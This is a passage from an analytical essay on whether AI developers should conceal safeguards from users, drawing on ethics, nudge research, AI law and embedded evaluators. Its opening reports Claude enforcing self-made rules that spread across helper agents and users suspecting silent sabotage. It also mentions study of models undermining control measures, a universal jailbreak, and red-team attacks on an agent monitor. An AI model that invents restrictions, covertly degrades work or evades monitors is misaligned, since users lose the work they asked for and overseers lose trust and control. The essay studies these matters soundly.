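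Arbus attributed some of the behaviour to excessive caution, in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made up during a long task. He said this also happened with other models and in Anthropic's own work. Nobody outside the company has confirmed his explanation, but it fits Keeper's account of a rule that began with one helper agent and spread to others.

Breunig considered the claims of sabotage unsubstantiated because he had seen screenshots and anecdotes but no complete records or repeatable experiments. He had run into a similar problem in his own experiments, where Claude would respond to an offhand remark by silently changing several variables before the next run. Written instructions to change one thing at a time largely fixed this. He had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models, and with models whose safety restrictions had been removed, so silent changes can occur without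 a hidden safeguard.

Some accusers also reported that Claude admitted fault when they confronted it. Breunig points out that models nearly always apologise to an angry user, even after good work, so users cannot tell from an apology whether the model sabotaged their work, made an honest mistake, or made no mistake.

### How far secrecy explains the distrust

Breunig attributes the lack of trust in Anthropic among people working at the forefront of AI largely to the June episode. The November accusations partly support him, because they repeated the June charge of silent interference and some critics were still citing the old card. Anthropic's denial was also harder to believe because the company had weakened answers on purpose before.

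But the distrust also had other sources. Many researchers objected to any restriction on their work, and Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals, visible or not. Harmless requests had set off the visible filters. Anthropic also stood to gain commercially from holding back other developers. AI agents make many choices that nobody reviews, so some users would probably have suspected foul play even if every safeguard had been visible from the start. Without a similar company that had never hidden a safeguard for comparison, it is impossible to say how much of the suspicion the June policy caused.

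### Who might have offset these safeguards

Nobody in these cases measured how carefully people checked answers before and after they learned about a safeguard, so the cases cannot show whether secrecy reduced risk compensation. Even with such measurements, Fable 5's hidden safeguard would have been a poor test. It was meant to protect the public from faster AI development, and it gave the engineer asking for help no reason to feel safer. The people who might have relaxed were those worried about an AI race, such as an official who decides that new rules can wait because Anthropic is already restraining its customers. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard to this group in the system card, though it hid the safeguard's operation from users.

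Risk compensation is more plausible with ChatGPT's routing, because the routing protects the person using it. A parent who knows that ChatGPT handles distress with extra care might monitor a troubled teenager's conversations less closely. Leaving individual messages unlabelled would not prevent this, and the same is true of any filter whose existence is public.

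## What accountability and public trust require

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their safeguards existed and concealed only when the safeguards acted. To stop users from offsetting a safeguard, a company would also have to conceal that it exists. The argument's fourth premise is that the harm avoided this way outweighs the drawbacks of concealment. The seat-belt studies and the headline experiments suggest that the harm avoided is often small. The drawbacks depend on who isn't told about the safeguard, and the company can avoid some of them without telling its users anything.

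### Checking, copying and consent

People outside a company can't test a safeguard separately unless they know it exists. Suppose a tester sends an AI system 1,000 dangerous requests and gets 10 harmful answers. The model itself may be refusing nearly all the requests, or it may be answering half of them while a filter blocks almost all of those answers. The difference matters if the company gives some customers a version with fewer filters, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, or if attackers find a way around the filters. The British testers who ran Astra without its cyber filters, for example, had to know that it had them.

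A company can answer this objection by showing the safeguard to an auditor who keeps it confidential. Users would still not know about it, but they would have to trust the auditor's judgement as well as the company's.

Secrecy also makes a safeguard easier to abandon. If a filter costs a million dollars a year to run and nobody outside the company knows about it, the company can remove it, save the money and hear no complaints. After an accident, a company could also claim to have had extra protections that never existed. Publicity makes both harder. Because Anthropic's pledge to pause development was public, journalists could report that the company had dropped it, although publicity did not prevent the company from doing so.

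A company has its own reasons to keep a good filter, since accidents bring lawsuits and drive customers away. Those reasons are weakest for rare disasters, because a company may go years without the filter before anything happens. Users also take longest to notice a hidden protection against rare disasters, so secrecy works best where outsiders have the least chance of noticing that a company has stopped protecting users.

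Other developers can't copy a safeguard they have never heard of. Suppose a filter prevents 100 harmful incidents a year at one company, and three rivals of the same size have nothing like it. If the company keeps the filter secret, it prevents 100 incidents. If the company publishes it, all four install it and their users offset a fifth of the benefit, it prevents 320. With *n* companies of equal size, publishing prevents more harm whenever:

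*f* > −(1 − 1/*n*)

With four companies, keeping a safeguard secret prevents more incidents only if users would offset more than three quarters of its benefit. The studies of seat belts and headline warnings found much smaller offsets. But engineers can share a design with each other without advertising it to users, which in this example would prevent 400 incidents. Rivals might also use a shared safeguard to release riskier systems, as in Modeling Cooperation's model. The benefit of copying is therefore a reason to tell other developers about a safeguard, but only a weak reason to tell users.

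Users have a stronger claim to know about a safeguard when it interferes with what they asked for. Drivers don't ask for a say over the steel bar in a car door, because it takes nothing away from them. But a security researcher whose legitimate request went to an older OpenAI model could complain about the mistake only after discovering the switch.

Finally, secrets get out. One with a 10 percent chance of leaking each year has only a 59 percent chance of lasting five years. After a leak, users can offset the safeguard, so the company loses the benefit of secrecy, and users know the company kept something from them. How much they mind depends on what it was. A driver who learns about the bar in the door has no reason to feel betrayed, but Fable 5's hidden safeguard worked against users who didn't know when it was acting.

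### A policy that the company could not announce

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the rule behind it, is incompatible with publicity. One of his examples is a large state that plans to absorb a smaller one. If it announced the plan, smaller states would unite against it and the plan would fail, so Kant concluded that the plan was unjust. *Publicity* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that passing this test does not show that a maxim is right. A state too powerful to resist could announce the same plan and still carry it out.

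A safeguard might protect users only while they are unaware of it. For example, an AI assistant might advise people on taking medicines at home, with a filter that removes nine tenths of the wrong doses from its answers. Users who don't know about the filter compare each answer with the leaflet in the packet, but those who do know stop comparing and take as many wrong doses as they would without the filter. The company's maxim is to hide the filter so that people keep reading the leaflet. If the company announced this maxim, the filter would do no good, so the maxim fails Kant's test.

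Some just plans also fail the publicity test. The police cannot announce the date of a raid on the mafia, but they can announce a policy of keeping raid dates secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses such an example to show that the result depends on how generally one states the maxim. It also discusses a refinement by the philosopher David Luban, who holds that defeat by publicity counts against a plan only when what defeats it rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds.

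Under Luban's refinement, it matters who bears the risk. People who use the assistant at home may stop reading the leaflet because they would rather save time and accept the same risk as before. They are risking their own health, so they have a good claim to make that choice, and the company prevents them from making it by hiding the filter. When the users are nurses and the doses are for patients, a nurse who stops checking to save effort endangers someone else, so hiding the filter from her is easier to justify. She has a better reason to check less if she would spend the time on other patients.

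The company could instead announce a general policy, telling users that its products may contain protections it does not describe and that they should check every dose. American agencies do something similar when they refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that such a policy can pass Kant's test if the public can debate the grounds for refusing and there are procedures to check how agencies use those grounds.

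Announcing the policy would still reduce the benefit of concealment somewhat. Suppose that 5 percent of doses are wrong without the filter and 0.5 percent are wrong with it. A user who thinks there is an even chance of a hidden filter expects 2.75 percent to be wrong, and so has less reason to check than someone who expects 5 percent. If users learn that the company puts a hidden filter in every product, they will know that the one they are using has one. A public policy of concealment can therefore still work, but only while users are unsure whether it applies to the product they are using.

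The American political philosopher John Rawls (1999) applied a publicity condition to moral principles. In *A Theory of Justice*, people choose principles on the assumption that everyone will know what the principles are and that everyone has accepted them. He distinguishes this from asking what would happen if everyone followed a principle, because everyone could follow one without this being widely known. If every developer hid its filters, users might stay careful and harm might fall. But once users knew about this practice, they would expect a filter in every product and take less care. Rawls was writing about principles for a whole society, not product design, but by his standard we should judge the practice by what happens when people know about it.

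### Sidgwick and secret morality

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who judged acts by how much happiness they produce, took nearly the opposite view. In *Methods of Ethics*, he argued that it may be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly, because other people might copy the open act with bad results. He added that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret.

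Sidgwick nevertheless gave several practical reasons against secrecy. People already tend to hide their wrongdoing, public disapproval can't restrain what nobody knows about, and concealing things usually damages a person's habit of telling the truth. The last is a danger for a company, because engineers who get used to understating a filter's success for the users' own good may find it easier to overstate it when sales depend on the figure.

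He also contrasted celibacy with lying. Society can openly allow celibacy because most people will want to marry anyway, but it cannot openly allow people to lie whenever they like, because the feeling against lying would fade once people considered it legitimate. Users' caution seems more like the feeling against lying, since it depends partly on the belief that nobody else is catching the errors. A well-known rule allowing companies to hide safeguards would weaken that belief.

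The argument for hiding safeguards has something in common with what philosophers call esoteric morality. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, defines an esoteric moral theory as one that, if true, gives some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it. The argument for hiding safeguards is not a complete moral theory, but users who accept it will suspect that they have hidden protection and may take less care. Its supporters therefore have a reason not to spread it, although Trammell published his version.

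Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", comparing it to the outlook of colonial governors. An AI company that hides a filter because it thinks its customers can't be trusted with the truth is open to the same criticism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), arguing that anyone who judges acts purely by their consequences must accept that some acts are right only if done in secret.

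In one of their cases, which also appears in the Polish version of the paper, *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), a soldier who has deserted faces life imprisonment and begs for mercy because he has two small children. Only one or two trusted people know about the desertion, so the general moves him to duties behind the front line and has the records destroyed. On this view, the general's mercy is right as long as it stays secret, because the army would fight less well if it became known that fathers could desert without punishment.

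De Lazari-Radek and Singer object that Rawls and the philosopher Bernard Gert exclude such acts by definition. They argue that whether such acts can be right is a moral question that needs an argument. The objection fits Gert, who defined morality as a public system, better than Rawls. Rawls denied that his conditions follow from the meaning of morality and thought the reasonableness of the resulting theory had to justify them.

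De Lazari-Radek and Singer's dispute with Brad Hooker bears more closely on AI. Hooker judges acts by the moral code that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted it, and he rejects the secrecy Sidgwick defended even where it would do the most good. But he allows people to break ordinary rules to prevent a disaster. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that revealing such an exception could cause a disaster, in which case Hooker's rule would require secrecy. Hooker's view might therefore also permit hiding a safeguard if that were the only way to prevent the kind of catastrophe in Trammell's example.

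In practice, the two sides are closer than this suggests. Hooker (2010) points out in *Publicity in morality* that his opponents accept strong reasons for openness in most circumstances. In their most extreme case, a surgeon could secretly kill one patient and use the organs to save four others. They accept that this would be right if perfect secrecy were certain, but think that in the real world it is probably better to tell doctors never to consider it. Hiding a filter is far less shocking than killing a patient, but an AI company can't count on perfect secrecy either, because its engineers know about the filter and its users constantly probe the product.

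A public defence of secrecy can also make people doubt a person's other statements. After debating Singer, the economist Bryan Caplan noticed that Singer now recommended giving about a tenth of one's income to the poor, rather than everything one could spare. In Bet On It's *Singer and the Noble Lie*, Caplan treated the paper on secrecy as strong evidence that Singer was pretending to be moderate for the greater good. One commenter thought Singer had only changed his emphasis. In a later Bet On It post, *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Caplan took a podcast interview with Singer as confirmation.

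Caplan may have misjudged Singer, but a denial from Singer would not prove that, because someone who did believe in well-meant concealment might also deny it. Similarly, if a company announced a general policy of hiding safeguards and users accused it of sabotage, its denial would not settle the matter.

### Defaults that survive disclosure

The imaginary medicine filter loses all its benefit once people know about it. Researchers have tested whether the same happens with real interventions, mainly by telling people about nudges, which steer choices without forbidding any. A common nudge is a default, the option that takes effect unless a person chooses another. Rea, writing for Carnegie Mellon University, says the worry behind these experiments is that if defaults work only because people don't notice them, people who know about a default may resist it or deliberately choose something else.

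In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2017) tested whether a default still influences people who have been told about it. Participants filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. The form had a default answer. The researchers told some participants about the default before they filled in the form, and told others afterwards and let them revise their choices. The default continued to influence decisions despite the disclosure.

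Bruns and colleagues (2018), in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, found a similar result with contributions to climate protection. A default raised contributions, and its effect did not change significantly when participants were told about its likely influence, its purpose or both.

Disclosure may still matter in some cases, despite these results. The advance directive was hypothetical, so participants had little at stake and little reason to resist. Those who learned about the default afterwards had already made a choice and may not have wanted to change it. People may also react more strongly to a default they dislike. In a conference poster, Chew (2023) reports that disclosing a default contrary to people's preferences provoked reactance, the urge to push back against pressure, and that this explained the disclosure's effect on their interest in recording their wishes for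 medical care. The poster's figures need checking, because the indirect effect it reports, 2.48, cannot lie so far outside its own confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.18.

A default also differs from a filter because it changes an outcome only if the person goes along with it, so disclosure could weaken it directly. A filter removes a wrong dose whatever the user thinks, so disclosure can reduce its benefit only by changing users' other behavior, for example if they stop reading the leaflet. The nudge experiments measured whether people kept the default, not whether they became less careful elsewhere.

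Suppose a chatbot deletes conversations after a day unless the user changes the setting, and the company explains this clearly. Nearly everyone may leave the setting alone, so by the measure used in experiments on nudges, the default would still work after disclosure. But some users may now type in medical details they would otherwise have kept to themselves, and this risk compensation could offset part of the privacy the default provides. The experiments on nudges are therefore evidence against the fear that disclosure makes an intervention ineffective, but they don't measure how much risk compensation disclosure causes.

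### What companies may lawfully conceal

Recent AI laws require more openness towards regulators than towards the public. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. These companies must also give businesses that build products on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do, subject to protection for trade secrets. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, which the Act calls systemic.

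The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in 2025, describes one way to meet those further duties. Companies that sign it send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model that covers its safeguards. They publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove details that would make a safeguard less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information.

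The exception for effectiveness clearly covers a filter's triggers, which attackers could exploit. Its wording might also cover a safeguard that would work less well because people relied on it, though a company would have to show that the danger was real. Even then, the company could hide the safeguard only from the public, because the AI Office would still receive the report.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows, and keep the full version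 for five years.

A company might argue that hiding a filter protects public safety because people would become careless if they knew about it. Explaining this reason for redacting it would reveal much of the secret, since readers would learn that the company had an undisclosed protection they might rely on. The company could try a vaguer explanation, much like a Glomar response, which neither confirms nor denies that something exists, but regulators might not accept risk compensation as a reason for secrecy.

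SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company may therefore be allowed to leave out a detail but not to understate it. If a filter stops 99 percent of requests for help with biological weapons, a company that reported 90 percent to keep people alert would risk breaking the law.

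New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it closer to California's law, will impose similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027. Both laws focus on catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Wrong doses that harm one user at a time would normally fall outside that definition, so SB 53 would not require the company to reveal a filter that catches them.

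European rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine, address overreliance more directly. Once the rules apply, developers will have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily. Developers will also have to give deployers instructions covering the system's accuracy and limits. The rules do not require a notice each time a filter acts, so a company could leave individual interventions unmarked if it accurately told deployers in the instructions how far to trust the result.

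## Disclosing a safeguard without advertising protection

A company can disclose a safeguard without advertising the protection it offers. It can announce a filter without saying when the filter acts, describe it fully to an auditor and briefly to the public, or publish how often it fails. These options address different premises of the argument for hidden safeguards, and most of the evidence for them comes from outside AI.

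### A known policy with unknown instances

LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car that lets police find the car if it is stolen. Thieves may know that many cars in a city have the device, but nothing on the outside shows which ones. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply where LoJack became available, while other crime hardly changed. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* gives declines of 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles, though other causes may have contributed.

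A visible lock may only send a thief to the next car, but a hidden transmitter makes every car riskier to steal because thieves can't tell which cars have one. In the working-paper version of their study, Ayres and Levitt (1997) estimated that people who install LoJack, one such transmitter, receive less than a tenth of its total benefit to society.

The study provides little evidence about risk compensation, because the owners know they have LoJack. An owner who expects to get the car back might park it on a darker street, and neighbours might also take less care. Crooked Timber's *Lojack as a collective good* (2004) points out that someone surrounded by LoJack users has little reason to buy it. Total thefts, including any caused by carelessness, still fell, so carelessness did not cancel the deterrent. But Ayres and Levitt did not measure precautions, so their data cannot show how much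 less care people took.

New Zealand tried something similar with speed cameras. Police had used mobile cameras openly since late 1993, mainly on stretches of road with a record of speed-related crashes. In mid-1997, one of the four police regions began hiding them on 100 km/h roads. *The relative effectiveness of a hidden versus a visible speed camera programme*, by Keall, Povey and Frith, evaluated the first year. Compared with the rest of the country, speeds, crashes and casualties fell both at the usual camera sites and on 100 km/h roads generally. A road-safety review, GRSP's *Use of marked vs unmarked road policing vehicles* (2026), finds that elsewhere, too, visible enforcement works locally while covert enforcement has a wider effect.

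The New Zealand police hid speed cameras in a publicized trial, and drivers presumably slowed down everywhere because a camera could be anywhere. The politician Tony Ryall, quoted in Scoop's *Poll-driven speed camera policy won't work*, objected that police had put a special road safety team on the road at the same time. If so, the team may explain part of the improvement.

Uncertainty helps LoJack and speed cameras deter thieves and speeding drivers, who have to allow for a device that may not be there. Uncertainty about protection has the opposite effect, because a user who knows that a filter has checked some answers, but not which, has slightly more reason to trust all of them. Announcing the policy helps with the fourth premise by avoiding some of the drawbacks of secrecy, but it does not keep perceived safety low, which the second premise requires.

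A deployer could, however, use the speed-camera method against carelessness itself. A hospital could tell nurses that it sometimes plants a wrong dose among an AI assistant's answers and records who catches it. A final check would keep planted errors from reaching patients. If 10 in every 1,000 answers are really wrong, and nurses miss errors as often as people missed tools in the baggage-search experiment, they would miss 3 of the 10. If the hospital planted 90 more errors, so that a tenth of the answers were wrong, nurses would miss only 1.6 of the real ones. That is a lot of extra work to catch one or two more real errors, so it makes sense only where a mistake would be serious.

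### Guarantees that nobody spells out

Central banks sometimes refuse to say in advance whether they would rescue a failing bank. This policy, known as constructive ambiguity, is meant to keep banks and their lenders careful because they can't count on help. The risk-taking it tries to prevent is moral hazard, which, like risk compensation, depends on how much protection people believe they have.

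Gropp and Vesala (2004), in *Deposit Insurance, Moral Hazard and Market Monitoring*, argue that a vague guarantee can encourage more risk than a precise one. If a government has promised nothing, a bank's lenders may assume that it will rescue all of them. Once a law insures depositors and nobody else, the other lenders know that their money is at stake. They then charge careless banks more, which gives those banks a reason to watch their own loans. In Gropp and Vesala's model, a lender demands this interest rate:

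rate = *r* + (1 − *m*)(1 − γ)(*r*ₗ − *r*)

Here *r* is the interest rate on a safe investment, *r*ₗ is the rate the bank earns on its loans, *m* is how carefully the bank monitors those loans, from 0 to 1, and γ is the chance of a rescue. Suppose *r* is 3 percent and *r*ₗ is 8 percent. A lender who sees an 80 percent chance of rescue charges the bank 4 percent if it doesn't monitor its loans and 3.5 percent if it monitors them halfway. A lender who sees no chance of rescue charges 8 percent and 5.5 percent. Monitoring halfway therefore saves the bank 2.5 points on uninsured debt when lenders expect no rescue, compared with half a point when they see an 80 percent chance of one.

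Insured depositors, however, stop caring how the bank behaves. In the model, explicit insurance makes the bank more careful only if insured deposits' share of its debts is smaller than the probability of a rescue that all lenders previously expected. A bank with insured deposits making up 60 percent of its debts becomes more careful if lenders had put that probability at 80 percent, but less careful if they had put it at 30 percent.

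Gropp and Vesala tested the model on 128 banks in the European Union from 1992 to 1998. Explicit deposit insurance was associated with fewer problem loans and steadier share prices, especially at banks with a lot of subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its other debts. Banks holding more than 12 percent of their country's banking assets showed no such change, probably because lenders expected a rescue with or without explicit insurance. Banks also shifted towards insured deposits, which weakened the effect.

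Only four countries in the sample ever lacked explicit deposit insurance, and two of them, Finland and Sweden, had banking crises at the start of the sample period. The main result held when Gropp and Vesala compared banks only within those four countries, but that left 56 observations. They also cite a study of 61 countries in which deposit insurance made banking crises more likely. They suggest that a stated limit works only if lenders believe it, and that constructive ambiguity could be better where institutions are weak.

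Even strong institutions can find it hard to keep to a limit on deposit insurance. In 2023, American authorities protected all deposits at two failed banks, including money above the insured maximum. *Deposit insurance and market discipline* describes how that year's interventions revived the debate over whether to make full coverage explicit.

The banking evidence counts against the second premise, because silence can leave people believing they have more protection than they do. A hospital might assume that its supplier's medicine filter catches every error, when the filter checks only for wrong doses. If the supplier disclosed this limit, the hospital would know that its staff still had to check for dangerous drug combinations. If the hospital had assumed there was no filter, the same disclosure would make it less careful. As with deposit insurance, a clear statement increases care only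 among people who expected more protection than it promises.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Showing a safeguard to an auditor in confidence reduces the loss of accountability considered in the fourth premise. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

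Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as its own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff may share almost anything with them except customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.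 Evaluators with the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access do narrower reviews and need the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's task is the closest to auditing safeguards. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the measures that control them, and whether anyone could detect it.

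These terms fall short of an employee's access. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, and that OpenAI can limit which supporting evidence Apollo publishes, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and that Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI told critics that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An evaluator who can look only where the company allows may miss a safeguard the company has quietly switched off.

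Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable when attackers could exploit a weakness, and it is easier to defend than permanent secrecy because the public eventually learns what was wrong.

The embedded teams are too new to have shown much, but earlier reviews suggest how the arrangement could work. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, so it could judge evidence the public couldn't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey in the report gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR also lists a three-week exercise in October in which a METR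 employee and a Redwood Research employee attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

A reviewer can lower public confidence in a safeguard without revealing how it works. But people who hear only that a company has embedded evaluators may feel safer, especially if the company advertises the evaluators more than their findings. Nobody has measured whether embedded evaluators affect how carefully people use AI.

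### Publishing failures and gaps

A company can also tell users where a safeguard fails. The most useful figure is how many errors remain, rather than how many the safeguard removes. A filter that removes 90 percent of errors leaves 0.5 percent of answers wrong if the model was wrong 5 percent of the time, but 2 percent if it was wrong 20 percent of the time. Suppose checking an answer takes one minute and an undetected error wastes an hour. Checking is then worthwhile if more than one answer in 60, or about 1.7 percent, is wrong. That makes it worthwhile only in the second case, although the company could truthfully say in both cases that the filter removes 90 percent of errors.

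A single average can also mislead. Suppose half the questions to a medical assistant concern doses, where the filter leaves 0.1 percent of answers wrong, and half concern combinations of drugs, where it does nothing and 3 percent are wrong. A user who knew only the overall error rate, 1.55 percent, would stop checking and miss about 15 errors in every 1,000 answers, nearly all of them about combinations. With separate figures, the user would know to check the answers about combinations and could skip those about doses.

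Like stated limits, accurate figures make people more careful only if they had overestimated their safety. The headline experiment in which marking true stories removed the offset gives some support to this kind of disclosure, because readers could see which stories had not been checked. No equivalent test exists for AI error rates.

Failure rates are hardest to publish for attacks and rare disasters. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a general way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. Customers would have learned little about what a determined attacker could do from a percentage based on the company's own tests. They would have learned more from a statement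 that experts had broken the safeguards and that no government tester had confirmed the repair.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) contains a disclosure of this kind. Limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had produced new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. The announcement gave other developers a reason to trust similar tests less. OpenAI had also paused access to the model, so it did not rely on disclosure alone to make people careful.

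### Limits on behaviour

A limit on behaviour addresses the first premise by removing the freedom to offset, which is Hedlund's control factor. In Trammell's model, a fixed cap on capability preserved the whole safety gain even though the developer knew about the cap. The company can make the limit public, so users lose no information and outsiders can see whether the company keeps to it.

Road traffic shows how much a public limit depends on enforcement. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Speed Limit Enforcement* reports that crashes fall as police enforce speed limits more. Its formulas imply that doubling enforcement reduces crashes by 3 to 18 percent, depending on the study. A voluntary cap on an AI system is even weaker because the developer can drop it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

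Many AI safety policies allow more dangerous models if the safeguards are better, rather than setting a fixed limit. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the developer decides under such policies whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

In Trammell's model, suppose a rule limits capability to half the amount of safety work. With k at 0.5, survival is 0.61 when S is 1. When S rises to 2, the limit rises from 0.5 to 1, the developer uses all of it, and survival stays at 0.61. Without the rule, survival would fall to 0.47, but under the rule the developer still uses the whole safety gain to increase capability. A fixed cap of 0.5 would have raised survival to 0.78. The developer prefers the conditional rule to the fixed cap because its expected utility is 0.91 instead of 0.78, and anyone else who benefits enough from the more capable system might prefer it too.

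Deployers and users need different limits. A supplier's contract could cap the number of patients a hospital serves with an assistant until the hospital has tested it. Hospital software could block a dose from being recorded until a nurse had separately entered the figure from the leaflet, so she would do this check however much she trusted the assistant. But limits work best on behaviour that someone can observe, and attention is hard to observe. The nurse might still pay less attention to the patient's allergies, which the software doesn't require her to enter.

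The table compares the arrangements for each group. Many of its entries are inferences, because nobody has tried these arrangements side by side with the same AI system.

| Arrangement | Developers | Deployers | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known policy, unknown instances | Little use for their own safeguards, which they can inspect | Can plant errors to keep staff checking | More careful if it tests them, less careful if it protects them |
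| Ambiguous protection | Possible only for safeguards that others run | May assume the supplier covers more than it does | May assume the same |
| Stated limits of protection | Must identify the gaps first | Learn what they still have to test | Learn which answers to check, if they read the statement |
| Full detail for auditors, summary for the public | Outsiders can challenge their judgement | Get an independent opinion without the secret details | May be reassured by the auditors' presence alone |
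| Published failure rates | Can correct overconfidence if they measure honestly | Can match human review to the remaining errors | Take more care if they had expected fewer errors, less if they had expected more |
| Enforced limits on behaviour | Prevent offsetting if the cap is fixed | Preserve the checks that a contract or rule requires | Preserve visible steps, but not attention |
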